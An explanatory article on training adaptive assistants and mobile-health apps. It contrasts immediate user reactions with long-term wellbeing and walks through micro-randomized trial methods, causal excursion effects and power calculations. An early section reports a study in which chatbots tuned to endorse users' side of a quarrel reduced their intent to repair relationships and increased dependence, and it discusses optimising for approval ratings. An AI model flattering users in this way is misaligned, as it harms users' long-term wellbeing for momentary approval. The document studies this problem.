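# Training adaptive assistants on immediate user reactions or on long-term wellbeing

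## Immediate reactions, later outcomes and the systems that learn from them

An adaptive assistant is software that uses data on how people responded before to choose its actions or replies. Examples range from phone reminder apps to general-purpose chatbots. People often use these assistants for goals that take weeks or months to reach, such as better heart fitness, a steadier mood or a repaired friendship. The responses the software can record, such as a click, a rating, a short walk or another message, come much sooner. Researchers in mobile health have worked on this gap between immediate responses and later outcomes for about a decade. Most of the terms below come from their work and apply to chatbots with a few adjustments.

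### A walking suggestion and a quarrel

HeartSteps is a phone app meant to get sedentary adults to walk more, with heart health as the long-term aim. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. The app has five *decision points* a day, which are moments when it chooses what to do. It can suggest a walk of two to five minutes, suggest getting up and moving for a minute or two, or send nothing, an option included because every notification interrupts the user. The team first planned a decision point for every waking minute, but settled on the morning commute, lunchtime, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and the time after dinner. Earlier data on people with jobs showed that a person's step count varied most around those times, which left the most room for change.

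The *proximal outcome* is the short-term response that an action is meant to change, and researchers measure it minutes to days later. For the HeartSteps suggestions, it is the number of steps a wristband records in the next 30 minutes. The length of that window was a judgement call. Five or even fifteen minutes might not give people time to act, while over a full hour the ordinary variation in movement would probably hide the effect of a one-minute stretch. The *distal outcome* is the long-term result that the programme is meant to improve, and researchers measure it weeks or months later. For HeartSteps, it is long-term physical activity.

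Another example is a user who is upset about a quarrel with a friend and discusses it with a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted either to endorse the user's actions or not to. Each message from the user is a decision point. The options are all the replies the model could write, but the most important choice in this example is whether to take the user's side or ask how the friend saw the quarrel. The proximal outcome is whatever the user does or reports straight afterwards. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, the quality of the replies, their trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again.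 A commercial chatbot might record a thumbs-up, a preference between two replies or simply another message. From here on, *user reaction* means a proximal outcome of this sort, which a chatbot can collect on the spot. The distal outcome is whether the friendship recovers and how the user is doing some weeks later.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether participants intended to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. This intention is closer to the distal outcome than a rating is, but it is still a proximal measurement because participants report it at the end of the chat, before any of them has apologised.

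HeartSteps sends what Qian and colleagues call "push" content, meaning that the system starts the exchange whether or not the person has noticed a need for help. A chatbot is closer to "pull" content because it mostly waits for the user to open it, and once the user has written something, it can hardly stay silent. HeartSteps chooses from three options, while a chatbot has a practically endless number of possible replies. HeartSteps also has a fixed five decision points a day, whereas a chatbot's number depends on how long the user keeps talking, which its replies can influence.

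Designers of health apps and designers of assistants also have different reasons for choosing a proximal outcome. The d3center, a research centre at the University of Michigan, describes two usual relations between proximal and distal outcomes in a health app. The proximal outcome may be a short-term version of the distal one, such as today's step count when the distal outcome is average daily steps over a longer period. Or it may be a *mediator*, a link in the causal chain that the designers believe leads to the distal outcome. For someone trying to quit smoking, a relaxation exercise may lower stress over the next two hours, and lower stress may delay a relapse. A thumbs-up under a reply about a quarrel does not fit either description well. It is not a short-term measure of whether the friendship has mended, and anyone who claimed that it helps to mend the friendship would need to explain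 how. The appeal of such judgements is practical. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), describes them as cheap to collect and easy to optimise.

Which outcome counts as distal depends on the system's purpose. Qian and colleagues also describe SARA, an app for collecting daily survey answers from young people who had recently binged on alcohol or used marijuana. Its designers wanted users to keep answering, so the distal outcome was the rate of completed surveys. In an app that treats substance use, completing a survey would at best be a means to the distal outcome.

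HeartSteps is a *just-in-time adaptive intervention* (JITAI), a system that aims to provide the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing internal state and surroundings (Nahum-Shani et al., 2018, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*). Besides decision points, options and the two kinds of outcome, a JITAI has *tailoring variables*, which are observations used to choose an option, such as location, weather or recent activity, and a *decision rule* that links those observations to an option. Some of the HeartSteps rule came from common sense. The software sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving or was already walking, and users could switch the suggestions off for up to eight hours. For the rest of a decision rule, developers need evidence about which option works when, and they often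 get it from micro-randomized trials, which randomize each participant again at every decision point.

### Learning from the next response, or from a sequence

A JITAI can use a fixed decision rule written by its designers, but this section concerns systems that revise the rule as data come in. Machine learning researchers usually call such a rule a *policy*. It maps what the system has recorded about the situation to an option, or to a probability for each option. In HeartSteps, the situation might be a dry Tuesday lunchtime with the user at the office. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the policy is the trained model, which assigns probabilities to possible replies.

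The *reward* is the number that a learning system is trained to make as large as possible. Someone has to decide what it measures, such as steps in the next half hour, a mood rating or a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods in which software tries options, records the rewards and shifts its policy towards whatever produced higher rewards. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) applies such methods to JITAIs and examines a difficulty that textbook accounts leave out, which is that the software often has to infer a person's situation from sensor data and can infer it wrongly.

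The simplest version that takes the situation into account is the *contextual bandit*. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler in front of several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them, and "contextual" means that the best machine may change with the circumstances. Write $S_t$ for the situation at decision point $t$, $A_t$ for the option chosen and $R_t$ for the reward that follows. A contextual bandit estimates

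$$E[R_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

for each option $a$ and favours the option with the highest estimate, while still trying the others now and then in case the estimates are off. Effects on later situations do not enter the calculation. Websites used the method to place advertisements and news articles, and Lei (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, reformulated it for health apps, where clinicians and researchers want a policy that they can interpret.

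Full reinforcement learning looks further ahead. It seeks the policy that makes the expected value of a whole stream of rewards as large as possible:

$$E[R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. When $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains, and the learner has the same goal as a contextual bandit.

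Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app can send a walking suggestion at lunch and another in the evening. The lunch suggestion adds 100 steps. The evening suggestion adds 300 steps if it is the first of the day, but only 150 if the user already got one at lunch. A contextual bandit sends both, because each adds steps when it is sent, and the day's gain is 250 steps. A full reinforcement learner compares $100 + 150\gamma$ for sending at lunch with $300\gamma$ for waiting until evening, and waits whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than two thirds. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), it gains 300 steps from a single message.

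Adding the number of recent messages to the bandit's inputs would not fix the problem. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) notes that recent health apps use contextual bandits with hand-made features such as the recent "dosage" of treatment. In the invented example, such a bandit would correctly predict 150 steps instead of 300 from the evening suggestion, but it would still send both messages. The method assumes that its actions don't affect later situations, so its lunchtime calculation leaves out the effect of a lunchtime message on the evening.

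Bandits are still the more common choice in health apps because they have much less to estimate and so need less data. To learn how actions shape later situations, software has to model the whole chain from situation to action to next situation. *reBandit* (2024), which presents a learning algorithm for an app that aims to reduce cannabis use, calls this infeasible in mobile health, where data are scarce and outcomes noisy.

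A longer horizon also does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In the example above, even the far-sighted learner only adds up half-hour step counts. If more steps in those half hours do not lead to more activity in the long term, the learner will optimise for the wrong total. A designer therefore has to decide how far ahead the system counts rewards and, separately, whether the reward measures what the programme is for. Both issues arise with chatbots, because a standard way to train them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores replies using a model of which ones people prefer, and those preferences usually come from within a single session.

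### What the studies mean by wellbeing

The distal outcome is fairly easy to name for a step-counting app, but harder for a chatbot that people consult about quarrels, jobs and low moods. For the chatbot it is usually called wellbeing, a vague term. Anderson and colleagues use it in a broad, non-clinical sense to mean how well an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, rather than whether it makes them feel better at that moment. Their example is an athlete who is in real discomfort in the gym but proud of a personal record. The outcomes they have in mind include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

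Trials need something narrower, and most use short questionnaires that other researchers have already tested on large groups of people. One that measures general wellbeing is the World Health Organization-Five Well-Being Index, or WHO-5. Respondents rate how much of the last two weeks each of five statements was true, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time): they felt cheerful, they felt calm, they felt active, they woke up rested, and interesting things filled their daily life (WHO, 2024). The sum of the ratings, multiplied by four, gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a reason to look further.

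Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which exists in several lengths. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial with the companion chatbot Replika, used the 20-item version. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app, used three items on how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, each scored from 1 to 3, for a total between 3 and 9. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used eight loneliness items with four possible answers each. A one-point change therefore means something different in each trial.

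The PHQ-4 is a four-question screen often used for both depression and anxiety. It is also called the PHQ-GAD-4 because it combines two questions from a depression questionnaire (the PHQ) with two from an anxiety questionnaire (the GAD). In McGill's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)*, each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 12, and 9 or more indicates severe distress. Each pair of questions also has its own score from 0 to 6. A score of 3 or more on either pair is a positive screen, which is a reason for further assessment but not a diagnosis.

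Other distal outcomes are behavioral, such as whether people still walk more after some months, have kept weight off, or can still use a skill once they no longer have access to the assistant. Wristband data avoid a bias that affects questionnaires, since people may give answers they think will please the researchers. But a step count doesn't measure whether the walker feels any better.

Momentary mood is a different measurement from all of these. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, a 60-day study of text messages based on cognitive and dialectical behavioural therapy, participants rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours after the time set for each day's message. This proximal outcome is a sensible one for a text message, but it does not show whether the person's life is going better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*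 (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was after every conversation, and the researchers assessed psychosocial health separately, over a month.

Other studies mix measures of current feeling with measures that cover a longer period. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave participants a set of questionnaires before a 20-minute chat, directly after it, and again two to three weeks later. The set included the WHO-5, depression and anxiety questions, and two measures of current feeling, and the researchers combined them all into a single wellbeing score. A WHO-5 form filled in straight after a chat covers nearly the same two weeks as the form from half an hour earlier, so any change in the answers mostly reflects how the person feels while answering. Only the form filled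 in two to three weeks later can show a change in how the person's life has been going.

Judging an assistant by its proximal outcome assumes that success there will carry over to the distal outcome, an assumption Qian and colleagues state openly for health apps. It may well carry over. Someone who walks after each suggestion may become a more active person, and someone who stops opening the app may have stopped because they now walk without it. But a user can also like every reply and be no better off a month later, or be worse off. When does raising the proximal outcome fail to raise the distal one, or even lower it, and what can a designer do about it?

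## How a micro-randomized trial works

Developers first need to know whether sending a message changes what people do next, and at which moments. If it produces a gain in the proximal outcome, they can then ask whether that gain carries over to the distal one. A *micro-randomized trial* (MRT) tests this first effect by randomly deciding, at every decision point, whether to send a message. The HeartSteps team ran one with 44 adults over six weeks.

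### One decision point, 210 times

The team first fixes the decision points. HeartSteps had five a day for 42 days, or 210 per person, at times that each participant picked at the start. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (Bao, Bell and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials with very different schedules. A trial of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, had one decision point a day, at 8 pm. In a trial with smokers, the software made a random choice every minute for ten days.

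At each decision point, the software checks whether the person is *available*, meaning that both sending and not sending would be acceptable. HeartSteps users were unavailable during the driving, walking and switched-off periods built into its rule, for 90 seconds after a bout of activity, and whenever the phone had no internet connection. The app made no random draw at these times. Other trials define availability differently. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses the example of a smoking-cessation trial in which people were unavailable if they were driving or had turned on the phone's privacy mode. In *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial*, a study of young children and their parents, the parents listed their busy times in advance.

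A trial cannot measure the effect of messages at moments the check rules out. The HeartSteps phones could detect fast movement but could not distinguish a driver from a bus passenger, so the check ruled out both. The trial therefore provides no evidence about suggestions sent to bus passengers, and an app built on its results has to withhold suggestions from them too.

If the person is available, the software picks an option at random, with known probabilities. In HeartSteps these were 0.3 for a walking suggestion, 0.3 for an "antisedentary" one (stand up, stretch) and 0.4 for no suggestion. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes the original plan, which was to send a suggestion with probability 0.4, or about two a day, to avoid wearing people out. But in pilot testing, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or a coat pocket.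 The team therefore raised the probability to 0.6, expecting people to get three a day and see two.

The software then records the proximal outcome, here the number of steps over the next 30 minutes, and repeats the process at the next decision point.

### What a two-arm trial leaves out

In an ordinary two-arm trial, researchers would give HeartSteps to half of the participants and compare the two groups after six weeks. They would learn whether having the app helps, but not which messages helped or when to send them.

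Comparing the half hours after a suggestion with other half hours, in the records of people who had the app, can give a misleading estimate of the suggestion's effect. If the app mostly sends suggestions on dry days when the user is at the office, the comparison mixes the effect of the suggestion with the effects of dry weather and being at the office. Klasnja and colleagues point out that randomizing people once, at the start, does not prevent this kind of confounding.

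In an MRT, a random draw determines which half hours follow a suggestion. On average, those half hours are like the others in weather, workload, mood and everything else that preceded the draw, including things nobody recorded. Each participant also contributes half hours with and without a suggestion. Frequent walkers raise the step counts in both groups and infrequent walkers lower them in both, so most of the difference between people cancels out. Nobody can observe the same lunchtime both with and without a suggestion, so the result is always an average over many moments, and usually over many people as well.

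Some questions require people to stay in one group throughout a trial. BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, randomized its walking suggestions five times a day. But its designers also wanted to know whether an occasional day off from step goals would lead to more walking over the whole 120 days. Testing this meant keeping each person on the same regime for the full period, so the team randomized it once, at the start, according to Qian and colleagues. Micro-randomization and one-time randomization work well together, and the Drink Less micro-randomized trial was one arm of a larger three-arm trial.

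### The causal excursion effect

The quantity that researchers estimate from an MRT is the *causal excursion effect*, the average effect on the proximal outcome of acting rather than not acting at one decision point. Its exact definition needs some notation. At decision point $t$, let $A_t$ be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, let $I_t$ be 1 if the person is available, and let $Y_{t+1}$ be the steps in the following half hour. Each person arrives at $t$ with whatever the earlier draws gave them. From there, write $Y_{t+1}^{\text{send}}$ for the step count that would follow if they now got a suggestion, and $Y_{t+1}^{\text{silent}}$ for the count if they now got nothing. The effect is

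$$\beta(t,s) = E\big[\,Y_{t+1}^{\text{send}} - Y_{t+1}^{\text{silent}}\;\big|\; I_t = 1,\; S_t = s\,\big].$$

The condition on $I_t$ restricts the average to people who are available at time $t$. $S_t$ contains the circumstances the researchers want to examine, such as the day of the study or whether the person is at home. If they leave $S_t$ empty, they get the effect at $t$ averaged over all circumstances, including weather, location and past messages.

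The word "excursion" refers to the path leading up to $t$. The app follows the trial's own random schedule until then and departs from it for a single step, in either direction. The size of the effect can therefore depend on the schedule. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends one message every other day with one that sends four a day. Under the heavier schedule, many people may have stopped paying attention, so one more message would do almost nothing. Similarly, the HeartSteps results describe the effect of a suggestion sent to someone who has been getting up to five a day, or three on average if always available, and the effect could differ under another schedule.

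Defining an effect in terms of how the trial assigned treatments is unusual in causal inference. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, recommend always reporting the treatment probabilities with the estimate. Bao and colleagues see the dependence on these probabilities as an advantage. If the designers chose a schedule that people could tolerate, a real app would probably use a similar one, and the effect of departing from it shows how to improve it. The argument is weaker for an app that sends far more messages than the trial did.

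### Estimating the effect

In HeartSteps, the probability of sending a suggestion was 0.6 at every decision point when the participant was available. Because this probability was constant, a reasonable estimate of a suggestion's effect is the average step count after a suggestion minus the average when none was sent.

This simple difference can be badly wrong when the probability of sending a suggestion varies. Suppose an app sends a suggestion with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it is dry, with equally many rainy and dry decision points. Without a suggestion, people take 100 steps in the rain and 300 in dry weather, and a suggestion adds 50 in both. The app sends most suggestions in the rain, so the average after a suggestion is $0.8 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 350 = 190$ steps. Most decision points without a suggestion are dry, so the average without one is $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8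 \times 300 = 260$. The simple difference is therefore $190 - 260 = -70$ steps, even though a suggestion adds 50.

The remedy is to give more weight to the draws that were unlikely. Each observation gets the weight

$$W_t = \frac{\tilde{p}_t(A_t \mid S_t)}{p_t(A_t \mid H_t)}.$$

The denominator is the probability, given the person's history $H_t$, of the option the trial assigned. The numerator is a reference probability that may depend only on $S_t$. With a reference of 0.5, a suggestion in the rain gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and a suggestion on a dry day gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted averages are 250 steps with a suggestion and 200 without, which gives the correct difference of 50.

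Boruvka and colleagues built these weights into the *weighted and centered least squares* estimator, which has become a standard way to analyse MRTs. It finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the following sum, over all people $i$ and decision points $t$, as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_{it}\,W_{it}\,\big[\,Y_{i,t+1} - Z_{it}^{\top}\alpha - (A_{it} - \tilde{p}_{it})\,S_{it}^{\top}\beta\,\big]^2$$

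Here $\tilde{p}_{it}$ is the reference probability of sending. The term $Z_{it}^{\top}\alpha$ forecasts the step count from things known before the draw, such as the steps in the previous half hour. The term $S_{it}^{\top}\beta$ is the effect, which can be constant or, for instance, change linearly over the days of the study. The factor $I_{it}$ excludes moments when the person was unavailable.

"Centered" refers to subtracting $\tilde{p}_{it}$ from $A_{it}$. After weighting, the centered term averages zero whatever happened before the draw, so it is unrelated to any mistake in the forecast. The estimator therefore doesn't require a correct model of how a participant's history affects the next half hour. Nobody could write one down, since by the fifth week that history includes hundreds of step counts, locations and messages. A poor forecast makes the estimate of $\beta$ less precise, but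 in a large enough sample it doesn't push the estimate away from the true value, provided the model for the effect is right.

More familiar tools for repeated measurements, such as multilevel models, lack this protection. Problems arise when they include predictors that earlier messages may have influenced, such as the previous half hour's step count.

### What the HeartSteps suggestions did

Sending a suggestion raised the step count of the next 30 minutes by 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253, across all six weeks and both kinds of suggestion. The p-value was .06, so if suggestions had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. Qian and colleagues reanalysed data from 37 participants and estimated the effect at 0.131 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.268. In percentage terms, the interval runs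 from just below zero to a gain of about 31%.

The average hides a steep decline. When Qian and colleagues let the effect change in a straight line with the day of the study, they got

$$\hat\beta(\text{day}) = 0.507 - 0.018 \times \text{day},$$

counting the first day as zero. That is a gain of 66% on the first day (167 steps) and 16% by the middle of the trial. The evidence for the decline (p = .005) is much stronger than the evidence for the six-week average. The line reaches zero around day 29 and then goes below it, but this probably reflects the choice of a straight line more than any harm from late suggestions. The team had suspected beforehand that people might get used to the messages or grow tired of them, though the decline alone can't separate those explanations.

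The kind of suggestion mattered too. Walking suggestions raised the step count in that half hour by 24% on average (59 steps, p = .02) and by 107% at the start (271 steps). Antisedentary suggestions had no detectable effect, but the evidence against them is weakened because some only asked people to stretch their arms, which a step counter would hardly register.

Qian and colleagues also found that a walking suggestion raised the step count by roughly 53% when participants were at home or at work, compared with about 5% anywhere else. This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .049) in an exploratory analysis, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a rule to build into an app.

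### What randomization secures and what it doesn't

The software draws each option at random, with a probability that depends only on the recorded history, so the draw cannot be related to anything else about the person's situation. Statisticians call this condition *sequential ignorability*. Researchers have to assume it in studies without randomization, but it holds by design in an MRT. They can still check that the software worked, for example by comparing how often people were at home when it drew a suggestion and when it drew nothing. The estimator also requires every option to have some chance of being drawn, which the designers ensure when they set the probabilities.

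The analysis still has to assume that a message to one participant doesn't change another's outcome. This would fail if two participants were colleagues who walked together at lunch, or if the app had a social feature. The analysis also assumes a form for the effect, such as the straight line above. Missing data can also undo the benefits of randomization. In the trial of therapy text messages in *Personalizing digital mental health*, the proximal outcome was a mood rating, which was recorded only if the person replied. If a message makes people in a low mood more or less likely to answer, the ratings after different messages no longer come from comparable moments.

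A micro-randomized trial also randomizes whether a message is sent, not whether it is read. About a third of the HeartSteps suggestions went unseen, so the effect of a suggestion that someone looked at may well be larger than 14%. The 14% figure is arguably more useful to a designer, because an app can decide only what to send.

Changes in the effect over time also need careful interpretation, because the group of available people can change. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) notes that some users may become unavailable because they take up regular walking and are already on the move when a suggestion is due, while others may get annoyed and switch the messages off. The effect in week six may then differ from the effect in week one partly because it is measured in different people.

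### How many participants a trial needs

HeartSteps had few participants for a trial looking for small effects. Liao and colleagues worked out when so few are enough. Researchers choose the *power* they want, usually an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and calculate how many participants they need. They measure the effect in standard deviations of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 shifts the average step count by a tenth of its typical variation.

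The calculation is easiest to follow if the effect $d$ stays constant throughout. The strength of the evidence then depends on

$$c = N \times T \times \tau \times \rho(1-\rho) \times d^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $T$ the number of decision points for each, $\tau$ the share of them at which people are available, and $\rho$ the probability of sending a message. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, $c$ has to reach about 7.9. With 210 decision points, 70% availability, a sending probability of 0.4 and an effect of 0.1, each participant contributes about 0.35, so 23 people would do. With a single decision point at which everyone was available, the same effect would require about 3,300.

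Liao and colleagues calculate that detecting an average effect of 0.1 takes 32 people instead of 23, because their test corrects for small samples and lets the effect follow a curve over the six weeks, which takes three numbers to describe instead of one. If availability falls to 40%, they need 52 people. Halving the effect to 0.05 raises the requirement much more, to 112 people at 70% availability and 193 at 40%, because the formula squares the effect. Planning for the stress-reduction trial in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* was also sensitive to effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.2 over four days required 30 people, but detecting an effect of 0.15 required 51.

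The sending probability, $\rho$, matters less. The product $\rho(1-\rho)$ peaks at 0.25, when sending and not sending are equally likely, and is 0.24 when $\rho$ is either 0.4 or 0.6. So the product did not change when the HeartSteps team moved from two suggestions a day to three.

More decision points help only if the app can use them without wearing people out, and some services have only a few. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a protocol for trials on a mental health website, allows two decision points per visitor, within a single session, so statistical power comes mainly from the number of visitors.

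Liao and colleagues tested their formula on simulated trials and found it fairly robust. Power stayed near 80% when the effect followed a somewhat different curve from the planned one, and it changed little when a person's successive step counts were correlated. Power fell to about 70% in some simulations where step counts varied more after a message than without one. A trial will also be too small if its planners overestimate the effect or how often people are available. The HeartSteps illustration assumed that the effect would start at zero and peak around day 29, as people learned and practised the suggested activities, but in the real trial it was largest on the first day. The formula covers numerical outcomes and two options. Later work such as *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends sample size methods to several options and yes-or-no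 outcomes.

### A longer trial with heart patients

A more recent trial, VALENTINE, tested similar messages on 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation, the supervised exercise programme that follows a heart attack or heart surgery. Each received a smartwatch and, for six months, had a 25% chance of getting a text at each of four daily decision points. The proximal outcome was the step count over the next 60 minutes. Atluri (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, reports 70,552 randomizations, with participants available at 75.9% of the decision points. Participants counted as available if their watch had recorded a heartbeat in the previous half hour.

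During the first 30 days, a text raised the step count by 17% among people with a Fitbit (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and by 10% among those with an Apple Watch (−1% to 20%). As in HeartSteps, messages had a modest effect early on. After the first month, results differed by device. The first-month figures don't establish that texts work better on a Fitbit, because the two intervals overlap widely, the devices count steps differently, and which watch people got depended on the phone they owned.

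Atluri then looked for the circumstances in which texts worked best, which is the main purpose of an MRT. The texts took account of the time of day, the weather and the stage of rehabilitation, and about half included the person's name. Using the name made no difference (a ratio of 0.99 on both devices over the full six months), nor did weekends or the person's usual activity level. Texts that encouraged walking did slightly better than antisedentary ones on the Apple Watch, by 8% with an interval starting at zero, but no better on the Fitbit. Men responded more than women on the Apple Watch in the first month but not over the whole trial, and on the Fitbit over the whole trial but not in the first month.

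Of the 64 such comparisons in Atluri's tables, five looked significant, and about three would have by chance if none of these factors mattered. Even with over 600 randomizations per person, the trial gives a designer very little basis for a decision rule beyond the observation that texts helped in the first month.

### Where the analysis stops

All of these estimates cover only the proximal outcome, measured 30 or 60 minutes after the draw. Researchers can lengthen the window, but it soon includes the next decision points. In Drink Less, a notification had a large effect on whether people opened the app within an hour and a smaller one over 24 hours. Bao and colleagues wanted to follow the effect for up to five days. A three-day window includes two more evening draws, each with a 60% chance of another notification, so the probability of at least one more is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. Earlier methods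 compared only the windows with no further notification and so discarded about 84% of the data. Bao and colleagues recover part of this loss by using the fact that once someone has opened the app, later notifications can't change the outcome.

That approach extends the window by days, but the distal outcome is weeks or months away. In HeartSteps, up to 209 more draws follow the first morning's suggestion before the trial ends. A gain of 35 steps in half an hour doesn't show whether the person was any more active that week, let alone after the six weeks. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) uses the same kind of trial data to estimate how one decision affects an outcome measured at the end.

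## Measuring the effect of one message on an outcome weeks later

HeartSteps randomized each participant up to 210 times to receive a suggestion or not, so there were up to $2^{210}$ possible schedules of suggestions. With a few dozen participants, almost certainly no two had the same schedule. This is a serious problem for the usual methods of studying treatments that vary over time.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* discusses two of those methods. A *marginal structural model* predicts the final outcome under each fixed schedule, such as a suggestion every morning and nothing else. A *structural nested mean model* estimates what one message adds if no more messages follow it. Both work well with only a few treatments, but with hundreds they have more unknown quantities than the data can determine, unless researchers add strong assumptions. One such assumption, that only a person's current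 situation matters and not how they got there, is hard to defend for an app that may gradually wear people out. The second model also describes a schedule that no HeartSteps participant experienced, with a suggestion on the first morning and no more for six weeks.

### Changing one draw and keeping the rest

The *distal causal excursion effect* (DCEE) is the average change in the final outcome from acting rather than not acting at one decision point, while the trial's own random policy decides everything before and after it. In the notation of the previous section,

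$$\tau(t,s) = E\big[\,Y^{\text{send at }t} - Y^{\text{silent at }t}\;\big|\;S_t = s\,\big].$$

$Y$ is now a single number per person, measured at the end of the study. In both versions, the software draws at random as usual until $t$, takes the action shown in the superscript at $t$, and then resumes drawing at random. "Send" here means "send if the person is available".

Unlike the proximal effect, the DCEE includes the message's later consequences, such as a new habit, a muted phone or a weaker response to the next ten messages. It averages over all possible schedules of later messages, weighting each by its probability in the trial, so researchers don't have to model them separately.

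The trial's random draws make it possible to estimate this effect from the data. Take the people who were available at decision point $t$ and had the same recorded history up to then. Chance alone determined which of them got a message. Compare the final outcomes of those who did and those who didn't, average the differences over all histories, and multiply by the share of people who were available:

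$$\tau(t) = P(I_t=1)\; E\big[\,E(Y\mid H_t, I_t=1, A_t=1) - E(Y\mid H_t, I_t=1, A_t=0)\;\big|\; I_t=1\,\big]$$

This version leaves $S_t$ empty. Multiplying by the share of people available accounts for those the message can't reach. If a message adds 100 daily steps among available people and 80% are available, the DCEE is 80 daily steps. The proximal effect isn't multiplied this way because it describes only available people.

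Researchers can use weights and a forecast of the outcome, much as in the proximal analysis, instead of finding participants with identical histories. A bad forecast again only makes the estimates less precise. In simulated trials with 30 decision points, the estimates were close to the true values with as few as 30 participants, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Other teams can apply the method to any finished MRT that recorded a suitable final outcome, using free software that Qian (2026) documents in *Exploratory Analysis for Micro-Randomized Trial (MRT)*.

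### When one more message does harm

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* includes a small model of burden. Each message adds $b$ to the final outcome, but each pair of messages at consecutive decision points subtracts $a$. The app sends a message with probability $p$ at each decision point, and everyone is always available.

Now add one message somewhere in the middle of the trial. It brings $b$. It costs $a$ if there was a message at the previous decision point, which has probability $p$, and another $a$ if there is one at the next, which also has probability $p$. The DCEE is therefore $b - 2ap$. With $b = 10$ and $a = 8$, it is $10 - 16p$. (The first and last messages have only one neighbour, so for them it is $10 - 8p$.)

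| Probability of sending | Effect of one message (DCEE) | Gain from the whole schedule, per decision point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.12 |
| 0.7 | −1.2 | 3.08 |

The same message goes from useful to harmful as messages become more frequent. Two trials that send identical messages at different frequencies can therefore correctly report distal causal excursion effects (DCEEs) with opposite signs.

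The last column is $10p - 8p^2$, the average gain over sending nothing, ignoring the ends of the trial. A negative DCEE means that the app sends too much. People can still be better off with the app than without it, since the average gain is still 3.08 when the DCEE is negative. In this model the DCEE is the slope of the total gain as $p$ rises, and it reaches zero at the best constant probability, 0.625.

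A trial that measured only the proximal outcome could miss the problem. Suppose the final outcome is the sum of all the immediate responses, and burden weakens the response to the second message of a pair. The proximal effect of a message then includes any weakening caused by the message before it, but not the weakening it causes in the response to the next one. The proximal effect is therefore $10 - 8p$, which is 4.4 when $p$ is 0.7, even though the message lowers the total by 1.2.

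Researchers can see how the effect depends on the previous draw by including that draw in $S_t$. At $p = 0.6$, the average effect of 0.4 splits into −2.8 when the previous decision point had a message and 5.2 when it didn't. This suggests that sending at every other decision point would be better. That rule avoids consecutive messages and gains 5 per decision point, compared with 3.125 for the best constant probability.

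### Messages that make people unavailable

A message can also cost the app later opportunities, for instance if it annoys someone into muting notifications. In the simplest case there are two decision points, and a message at the first lowers the probability of being available at the second by $\rho$. If the messages are worth $b_1$ and $b_2$, the DCEE of the first is

$$\tau(1) = b_1 - p\,\rho\,b_2.$$

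The app would have sent the second message with probability $p$, so each lost opportunity to send it removes, on average, a fraction $p$ of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message is worth 10, $p$ is 0.6, and the first message lowers availability by 0.2. The average loss is 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the first message is still worth 8.8. But if people leave the app muted, the same loss recurs at every later decision point. After nine decision points, or less than two days at five a day, the total loss is 10.8, which is more than the first message's value of 10.

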